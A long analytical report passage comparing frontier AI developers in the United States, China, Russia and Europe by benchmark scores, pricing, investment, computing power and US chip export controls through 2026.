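| Firm | Country | Strongest product | Score | Points behind | Place on office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 | 1 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 | not in top 15 |
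| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 | 14 |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | 15 or more | 2 |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | US | Grok | – | – | not in top 15 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 18 | 3 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | – | – | 7 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 | 11 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 | not in top 15 |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | – | – | not in top 15 |
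| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 39 | not in top 15 |

The OpenAI and Google scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The DeepSeek and Z.ai scores are from late October. Meta's score is only an upper limit, because in October Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places and a Google model next at 50.

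Missing scores are common on a new edition. Raschka (2026) keeps an online gallery of model designs, and on 2 November only 15 of its 110 models had a score. The tests are also mostly in English, as Raschka notes, so a model's strength in Chinese adds little to its score.

### How the count changes with the distance

| Distance allowed | Firms that qualify on score | Count | Firms that may also qualify |
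|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 | |
| 5 points | the same, plus Google | 3 | |
| 20 points | the same, plus Moonshot | 4 | Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba, ByteDance |
| 35 points | the same, plus DeepSeek and Z.ai | 6 | Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba, ByteDance |
| 40 points | the same, plus Mistral | 7 | Meta, SpaceX, Alibaba, ByteDance |

Meta and SpaceX very probably belong in the 20-point group. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that both had models ranked above Kimi K3 in mid-September. K3 was then only nine points behind the leaders on the edition in use. Alibaba probably belongs in the group too. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Qwen4-Max is close to Kimi K3.1 Pro on office work, and that Alibaba says it beats that model at coding. The evidence for ByteDance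 is weaker, mainly a good result in Arena's popularity vote in March. The most likely count at 20 points is therefore seven firms, five American and two Chinese, or eight with ByteDance.

Setting the limit in months gives a similar result. Based on the lags in the previous section, no Chinese firm qualifies if the limit is three months. Moonshot and Z.ai qualify at six months, and DeepSeek also qualifies at eight.

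The American lead doesn't depend on any single company. On this index, Anthropic is 18 points ahead of Moonshot, OpenAI 15 and Google 13. China's standing on the index depends more on one firm. Without Moonshot, the best Chinese score in the table would be 32, though Qwen4-Max would probably make up much of the difference.

A different test can produce a very different list. The office-work column comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which gives models a web browser and a command line and sets them tasks from 44 occupations, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band. Judges compare pairs of results without knowing which model made them. Claude Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are within ten rating points of one another, and each has a margin of error of about 26, so they are effectively tied.

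No OpenAI model is in the top 15, even though OpenAI wrote the original tasks and has the second-best model on the broader index. The differences are not large, either. By the usual chess rating formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat Google's best model, in 14th place, about 68 times in 100. The order can change again on coding tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether software maintainers would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). These rankings can help someone choose a model for that kind of work, but they are a poor basis for counting frontier firms.

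### Earlier counts

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and "perhaps Meta and xAI") and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could make frontier or near-frontier models. Amodei had an interest in the matter and argued for tighter chip controls in the same interview, but the American half of his list has held up. Almost two years later, those five firms are still the only American contenders. Thinking Machines Lab, a newer American firm, released a model in November 2026, but it competes on cost.

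The top three firms have also been stable. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. The same three firms were on top in November, though their order changes. Within a few weeks in the autumn, first place went from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon and then to Claude Fable 5.2.

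The Chinese side has changed much more. Moonshot and Alibaba have joined DeepSeek, and Z.ai is close behind or level, depending on the test. DeepSeek, the only Chinese name on Amodei's list, is now 15 points behind Moonshot on the index. The Business Times cites a different ranking, from an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that uses LiveBench. DeepSeek was the top Chinese firm in that ranking, in sixth place, and three of the best 15 models were Chinese.

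### Why China has over 1,100 models and so few near the frontier

The same Bloomberg Intelligence report counts more than 1,100 large language models in China, but far fewer organisations there can train a frontier model. One developer can release many models in different sizes and versions. A company can also produce a model without training one from scratch. It can download open weights, train them a little further on its own documents and give the result a new name, much as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

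Having so many competitors may hurt the leading Chinese firms. Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea describes a brutal price war in which no firm may be able to gain an edge, and thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. He expects that it will need a shake-out and higher prices to become healthy, in which case a fall in the number of Chinese models would be a sign of strength.

### What it costs to stay in

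An internal Google memo that leaked in 2023 argued that frontier developers had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one from overtaking another. This describes the leading firms fairly well, since they overtake one another every few weeks, but it describes everyone else's prospects poorly, mainly because of the money needed to compete.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of leading-edge models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, it rises between eightfold and 43-fold in three years, so a firm that skips one generation must raise several times as much money for the next. The final training run is only a small part of research spending, so a newcomer with enough money for one successful run can't afford most of the experiments behind it, though it may be able to avoid some by following other firms.

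American firms have much better access to capital. Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, almost five times the Chinese total for 2025. The purchase price gives some idea of what American investors will pay, though it isn't new funding.

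Private investment figures may leave out too much of China's money. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees wanted to show that Chinese competition is unfair, but the support they list does help pay for models, and a private investment total can miss it.

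The figures also leave out what large companies in both countries spend on models from their own earnings, including Alibaba in China and Google and Meta in the United States. Alibaba's chief executive has set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, about ten times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That target is six years away, though, and much of the capacity would presumably serve Alibaba's cloud customers. The true ratio of total spending is surely lower than 23 to 1, but it is hard to say how much lower because cheap computing time and a friendly state shareholder have no clear price.

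Revenue from sales is eventually supposed to replace investors' money. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars in their stock-market debuts, which only makes sense if buyers expect enormous future profits. For now, Woodward and Rogoyski say, most commercial frontier developers carry a level of debt relative to income that few other industries would tolerate. In China, ByteDance's Doubao earns the most of any AI app, while DeepSeek and Tencent still offer their chatbots for free.

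A firm's exposure to a funding squeeze depends partly on what else it sells. Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance can cover losses on AI with profits from advertising or online shopping. Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable business to draw on. Anthropic and Moonshot lead the index in their own countries. If investors cut back their funding, the American lead might depend on Google.

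### Whether "the West" is the right unit

Every Western firm in the 20-point group is American. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems.

Europe's best-known contender is the French firm Mistral. Its Mistral Large 4 scores 26, 39 points behind the leader and six behind DeepSeek and Z.ai. In Raschka's breakdown by subject, it scores about 41 out of 100 for knowledge work, 32 for general questions, 19 for coding and 13 for science. The model is more competitive at office tasks than its total suggests, and weakest in coding and science, where frontier developers are improving fastest. The cost of entry would be a barrier under any law, though European regulation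 is a common explanation for the gap.

Britain can claim part of Google's success because Google DeepMind is based in London, but the owner is American and American export law applies. Canada's Cohere makes Command A+, one of the cheapest models to run on the office-work test. It isn't in the test's top 15, and neither is any model from a British, Japanese or South Korean company. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are all dependent states, as Woodward and Rogoyski use the term.

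In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries that depended on the models lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

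Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most states can respond to this by training their own frontier models. They recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources regionally, run models on hardware they control and keep open-weight models in reserve. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, America's allies would then be relying on technology from its main rival to protect themselves against Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that this is politically risky.

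The gap between the best models is therefore more accurately called an "American lead". "The West" is still a sensible unit for the question of law and ethics, because the claim that these are a handicap is about democracies in general. But a Western lead doesn't guarantee that people in Japan or Germany can use the leading models.

### Who uses Chinese models, and what they cost

Chinese models are much more popular than their distance from the frontier would suggest, even in the United States. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world.

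The 60% covers only OpenRouter's customers, who are probably unusually willing to switch models, since people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic don't go through OpenRouter. It also counts tokens rather than spending. If 60% of tokens cost $1 per million and the other 40% cost $10, the cheaper models would receive about 13% of the spending. However, OpenRouter has no record of use by companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, so the congressional committees think such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models.

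The committees questioned three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. All three said they chose models on performance, cost, response speed and flexibility, and that Chinese models were competitive on all four. Airbnb contrasted the "full flexibility" of open-weight models with the "limited flexibility" of closed ones. This is some evidence against Amodei's 2025 claim to ChinaTalk that customers showed little sign of preferring a model because its weights were open. But the sample is small, and the committees picked these companies because they were already using Chinese models.

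The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but that is the extreme case. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, about five times Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max. It charges $2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores ten points higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index. Meta's Muse Ember, a model for simple repetitive work, costs $0.10.

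The price of a finished task is a better guide, and by that measure the Chinese advantage may be gone. Artificial Analysis lists the cheapest models at each level of performance, and in mid-November only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the list. For every Chinese model in the comparison, a customer could find an American one that did at least as well for the same money or less. The comparison covers demanding tasks and models rented by the token, so the result may not hold for easy work or for companies that run the weights themselves.

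American customers may also become warier of Chinese models. The US government banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems in an order made public in October, and Cursor told the committees it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Uren is unimpressed by the security case against them, which relies partly on dangers that ordinary tests might not detect. Uren worries more that American firms will lose the market to models that are good enough and far cheaper. Uren's preferred remedy is for the United States to build a serious open-weight alternative.

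Wide use of a Chinese model doesn't necessarily fund the next one, because a developer earns nothing when a company runs its weights on private machines, unless the licence requires payment. Amodei predicted in 2025 that firms that start with open weights would often stop once they needed to make a profit. Alibaba has since kept Qwen4-Max closed, promising only smaller open versions, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such terms would bring in more revenue for research but would remove some of the flexibility and low cost that attracted customers like Airbnb.

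## How far Russia is from the frontier

Two Russian companies train large language models from scratch. Sber, a state-controlled bank and the country's largest, makes GigaChat. Yandex, a search company, makes the models behind its assistant, Alice. Other firms mostly adapt foreign models. By Sber's own figures, its newest model does about as well as good Chinese models on some tests but falls far behind on harder ones.

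### Russian models in use

All the models below are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token. The number of active parameters is therefore a better guide than the total to how much computation an answer takes.

| Model | Released | Parameters (total / active) | Origin | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 4 (Sber) | November 2026 | 708 billion / 41 billion | Sber's own training, about 20 trillion tokens | open weights, commercial use allowed |
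| GigaChat 4 37B (Sber) | November 2026 | 37 billion / 4 billion | Sber | open weights, non-commercial use by individuals |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (Sber) | July 2026 | 432 billion / 28 billion | Sber | open weights |
| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | before September 2026 | about 240 billion / 21 billion | disputed | closed |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM (Yandex) | September 2026 | 80 billion / 3 billion | Yandex's own training, 18 trillion tokens | open weights, experimental |

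The figures for GigaChat 4 come from Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026). Those for Alice AI LLM are approximate because CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) gives its size only as a multiple of Foundation's.

It is less clear how Yandex made Alice AI LLM. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026) reports that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, claimed in July 2026 that Yandex had only fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Yandex denied this. Sber competes with Yandex, but Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о разработке суверенной языковой модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* also uses Alice AI as its example of a Russian model that may contain foreign components.

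Yandex released Foundation two months later and said it had no such components. Foundation is a base model, so it can't yet work as an assistant. In Yandex's tests, it tied with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model in olympiad mathematics, and in writing code it beat an Nvidia model with four times as many active parameters. These are good results for a model of its size, but Yandex didn't compare it with any model near the frontier.

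Sber said in November 2025 that almost 20 million people, roughly one Russian in seven, used GigaChat each month, according to Gazeta.Ru's *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок* (2025). But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Sber has some protection from foreign competition in that sector. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, said in The Star's *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025) that putting confidential information into a foreign model is prohibited and that only Russian models should handle state data.

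### GigaChat 4 against Chinese models

Two days after GigaChat 4's release, no independent evaluator had tested it, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026). It therefore had no score on CAISI's scale or Artificial Analysis's index from which to estimate how many months it trails the frontier. The only evidence is Sber's technical report, which compares GigaChat 4 with models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, but not with Kimi K3.

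| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 | Better odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 71.3% | 61.8% | GigaChat, 1.5 times |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 23.9% | 43.4% | DeepSeek, 2.4 times |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 35.4% | 74.3% | DeepSeek, 5.3 times |

GigaChat 4 also scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, which would put it among the best open-weight models. It did much worse on DeepSWE, though both tests involve software engineering. Long tasks may be harder for GigaChat 4, or Sber may have trained heavily on problems like those in SWE-bench Verified, the better-known test.

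The Terminal-Bench result is a poor guide to general capability. In Sber's runs, Mistral Large 4 scored highest at 77.8%, 16 points above DeepSeek V4.1, although it ranks below DeepSeek V4.1 on Artificial Analysis's broader index. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which easily beat GigaChat 4 on DeepSWE, is itself 33 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

Sber's scores also change a great deal with the set-up. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's card for the previous model, gives that model 42.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The GigaChat 4 report gives the same model 64.7%. A different reasoning mode or testing software could explain the 22-point gap, but the gap is a good reason not to compare Sber's percentages with another evaluator's.

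The card allows a rough estimate of the lag. Across 15 tests, Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 and DeepSeek's V3.2 averaged 61.0. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, seven months before Sber released its model. The averages understate Sber's lag, since at least five of the tests are specifically Russian and DeepSeek scored more than twice as high on command-line tasks. As of July 2026, Sber was probably at least seven months behind DeepSeek.

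### What Russian-language tests can show

Sber's older claims rest largely on MERA, a Russian benchmark that combines school exam questions, arithmetic, language puzzles and other tasks. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a technical paper by the GigaChat team, reports a score of 0.670 for GigaChat 2 MAX, compared with 0.682 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.677 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.642 for GPT-4o. On the questions from Russia's school-leaving exam, GigaChat led with 0.581, against 0.536 for Claude and 0.457 for GPT-4o.

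That is an advantage for someone who wants help with Russian schoolwork. But MERA scores don't show how models rank globally, as Sber's own model card demonstrates. Between GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5, the MERA score fell from 71.2 to 67.3, while the score on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, rose from 8.6% to 42.6%. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest SWE-bench score of the three models and the lowest MERA score.

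The same card casts doubt on Vedyakhin's claim, in an interview carried by The Kathmandu Post (2025), that GigaChat Ultra Preview was on a par with "ChatGPT 5.0". Sber later compared the Preview's successor, version 3.1, with GPT-5 on Russian prompts, and it scored about 38 out of 100 on two such comparisons, where 50 would presumably be a tie.

### What Russian leaders say about the gap

Vedyakhin put Russia six to nine months behind the United States and China at Sber's December 2024 conference, according to Digital Watch's *Russia aims for AI leadership by 2030*. He gave the same figure in November 2025. Gref gave a similar figure in June 2026, but for the gap with China alone. He put Russia six to eight months behind China, and China about half a year behind the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России* (2026).

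Gref put Russia six to eight months behind China, and China six months behind the United States. If both lags have been steady, Russia is 12 to 14 months behind the American frontier, well over Vedyakhin's estimate of six to nine months. Either the gap grew in half a year or Vedyakhin was treating the American and Chinese positions as one. Gref didn't tie his figures to any older model that a Russian one had matched. Vedyakhin named GPT-5, but it was only three months old in November 2025, which doesn't fit his estimate. Both men also work for a company that wants more chips and has a product to sell.

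Their forecasts are gloomier than their estimates. In September Gref said he feared the lag would persist, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, replied that how people use a model is becoming much more important than its size. He may be right about economic benefits, but the view also suits a government whose developers are behind.

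The state's plans are mostly about ownership. An AI law that took effect on 1 September 2026 distinguishes "sovereign" models, which must be Russian at every stage, from "national" ones, which may include foreign open-source parts. Officials can't award either status until March 2027. Vedomosti reports that ministries have provisionally approved subsidised discounts on Russian AI products for smaller businesses and a tax deduction for developers, but neither has a budget or start date yet. Yandex plans to use what it learns from Foundation to build a single reasoning model that will let Alice carry out tasks.

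### Chips, money and people

Gref blames the gap mainly on computing power, and says Russia is China's equal in everything else. The scale of Sber's training makes this plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in pre-training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GigaChat 4 this gives 6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion, or about 4.9 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. Russia's largest known model therefore took only about one and a half times as much pre-training as a Chinese model that came out two years earlier.

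Two thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40% of their rated speed, could do that training in about ten weeks. A cluster of that size is small by American standards, and a sanctioned bank can evidently assemble the equivalent. The work around the final run is harder. Gref said in September that the winner is whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which fits the estimate that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its research compute on final runs.

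Western sanctions make chips harder to buy and more expensive to own. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* explains that without the manufacturer's support, a breakdown can mean replacing an entire machine, so Russian companies must buy spares or risk losing part of their capacity. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's head of AI development, said that Russian developers get round blocks to use foreign computing capacity, according to ProKazan's *Сбер и Яндекс заявили об отставании российского ИИ от китайского на полгода*. Any estimate based only on data centres inside Russia would miss that capacity.

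Gref hopes to run GigaChat on Chinese chips instead. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) points out that Sber would compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

Russian developers are also short of money. Valery Stromov, who runs Alice at Yandex, said that Western models receive 20 to 30 times as much investment as Alice AI. Outside estimates of Foundation's training cost range from 150 million roubles (about $2 million at 80 roubles to the dollar) for the main stage to about 4 billion roubles ($50 million) at the rental price of Nvidia systems. Even the higher estimate is a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

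Russian firms have few places to raise more money. Russia's stock market was worth 45% of GDP in 2020, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that shares in VK, which runs Russia's main social network, have lost more than 80% of their value in five years.

The effect of emigration is harder to measure. The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that most of Russia's tech talent fled after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. "Most" seems doubtful, since two Russian companies can still train large models, but losing a few dozen of the best researchers could do serious damage without noticeably changing the total. Developers interviewed by The Bell for *How Russia is losing the AI race* also described people leaving for better pay and more satisfying work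 abroad.

Russia appears to be training plenty of beginners. CNews reports that courses run by Yandex and partner universities will have more than 20,000 students this academic year, a third more than last year. AI360, an elite degree that Yandex runs with Sber, admitted 156 people in 2026, four-fifths of them olympiad winners or prize-winners. These students will take years to replace experienced researchers, and some will presumably leave as well.

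### Borrowing Chinese models

A Russian company with enough computing hardware can download and run the world's best open-weight model, usually a Chinese one, instead of relying on Sber or Yandex. Customers of Russia's main cloud platforms increased their use of foreign models several times over in 2026, and Kommersant reports that demand shifted mainly to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These users are only as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight models are, regardless of how far behind Sber's GigaChat is.

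Adapting such a model to Russian is cheap and works well. In *GigaChat Family*, T-Lite, which the Russian bank T-Bank built on Qwen, scored 80% on a programming test, compared with 33% for Sber's small open model, which was trained from scratch. T-Lite was also slightly ahead on general knowledge in Russian, 63% to 60%. Unmodified Qwen 2.5 did about as well as T-Lite on both tests, which seems inconsistent with the Sber blog that, according to The Moscow Times, found Qwen nearly unusable in Russian. But multiple-choice tests don't measure fluent writing, so Qwen may still have written poor Russian.

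Sber's Anton Frolov argued against this route in Sostav's *«Сбер» создает «суверенный» ИИ, чтобы снизить зависимость от иностранных моделей*, saying that retraining can damage the original model's knowledge and that access to updates is unreliable. The second problem is more serious because Chinese firms can stop publishing new weights, as Alibaba has done with its flagship. If others did the same, Russian companies would be left with an ageing model and no team able to build its successor.

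Training from scratch removes only part of this dependence. GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek's method for handling long texts, and Sber described *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview* as "inspired by DeepSeek V3". Developers everywhere borrow published ideas, and losing access to new ones would do little harm. But Sber recommends running GigaChat 4 on 16 Nvidia chips, and the alternative it hopes for is Chinese hardware.

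### Whether looser rules have helped

If weaker legal and ethical limits gave Russian developers a measurable advantage, it should appear as a lead on some demanding test or as a shrinking gap. Sber's figures show no such lead over the frontier, and its executives don't describe the gap as shrinking. Russian training data more simply explains the strong results on Russian exam questions. But a chip shortage this severe could easily hide a small benefit, so Russia is a weak test of whether rules slow developers down.

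Russian developers also face domestic restrictions. The Bell reported, in an undated article that predates the current models, that chatbots could not discuss the war or criticism of Vladimir Putin, and that Sber's censorship was strict enough to make GigaChat "simply unusable". Regulators' campaign against tools that bypass internet blocks also affects developers who use them to reach foreign AI systems. Developers that want sovereign status under the new law cannot use foreign components, so they cannot start from Chinese weights.

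## Chips, talent, data and electricity

Chinese developers also complain of a chip shortage, though they have far more chips than Russian developers do. Of the four inputs, chips limit Chinese developers most and electricity least.

### How much computing power each side has

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio would presumably be lower for richer Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

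Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where chips end up. It finds that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures count chips by location, so a Malaysian data centre that rents all its capacity to a Chinese company adds nothing to China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that counts of China's AI systems are lower bounds, because little information about them is public.

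To add up different chips, analysts convert them into equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer, began shipping in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of roughly two million. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

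The gap in computing capacity is even wider between the largest sites than between the national totals. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Figures for individual training runs are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. It finds that the gap in training compute has grown since then, though not dramatically. Extra compute doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro probably performed poorly for the amount of compute used to train them.

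A follower also has to keep up with the leaders' growth. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a Chinese developer had started 2025 with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power and doubled its own that year, it would have ended the year with a twentieth of OpenAI's.

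### Why speed, memory and numbers all matter

An AI chip has a logic part, which does the arithmetic, and memory, which holds the model's weights and feeds them to the logic. If the memory is too slow, the logic sits idle, so the best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the logic.

Hardware running a model with 40 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read 40 gigabytes from memory to write one token. Huawei's Ascend 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes a second, so it could do this at most 40 times a second, however fast its arithmetic was. The 950DT has the same logic but moves 4 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 100. Operators partly get around this limit by serving many users with each reading of the weights. Memory speed also matters less while the model is processing a prompt, because it can handle many tokens at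 once, and Huawei sells the 950PR for that stage.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 3.5 | 270 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 9 | 288 GB | about 20 TB/s |

The Rubin figures come from Tom's Hardware, and most of the others come from Epoch AI's study of Huawei's prospects. Some reports rate Huawei's chips more highly. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, but that ranking can't be based on arithmetic speed, because the two Nvidia chips have the same rated speed.

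Epoch AI expects the AI chips Nvidia makes in 2026 to have about 26 times the total computing power of Huawei's, or 23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000. It expects Nvidia to make about four times as many chips, 5.9 million against 1.5 million, and Nvidia's average chip is between six and seven times as fast. Huawei's total computing power would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, also estimated 4% for 2026 and expected 2% for 2027.

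These figures are rated specifications, and Huawei's chips probably achieve a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. But Huawei is good at linking chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, although it draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. Huawei may also be competitive on price for work that depends on memory speed. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as a B300 at $40,000.

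Memory is what currently holds back Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic about logic. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. But a logic die is no use without memory, and Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how little Chinese HBM there is:

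| Chips in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower type, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled foreign HBM |

A third of the chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

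As Chinese memory makers expand, the weakness of China's logic chips will matter more. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

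### The export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. BIS says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips critical for military advantage, so any effect on commercial language models is officially a by-product.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832.

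| Date | Change | Best Nvidia chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | limit on chips with both high TPP and fast links to other chips | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | link speed no longer counts; new limit on TPP per unit of area | H20 |
| December 2024 | new controls on HBM and chipmaking tools | H20 |
| 2025 | licence needed for the H20 | none without a licence |
| January 2026 | case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, with a licence |
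| November 2026 | licence needed for large-scale rental outside the United States | H200, with a licence |

The first rule covered only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but basically the same computing speed for AI work. A year later BIS stopped counting link speed and adopted performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, so the rule now covered both chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) notes that BIS extended licensing to 43 countries at the same time, to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.

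In December 2024 BIS added controls on the parts and machines that China needs to make its own chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking equipment and related software. Because of the memory control, Huawei depends on stockpiled and smuggled HBM. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which covers the checks that chip manufacturers and packagers must make. Many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910C had reportedly come from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that also makes Nvidia's chips.

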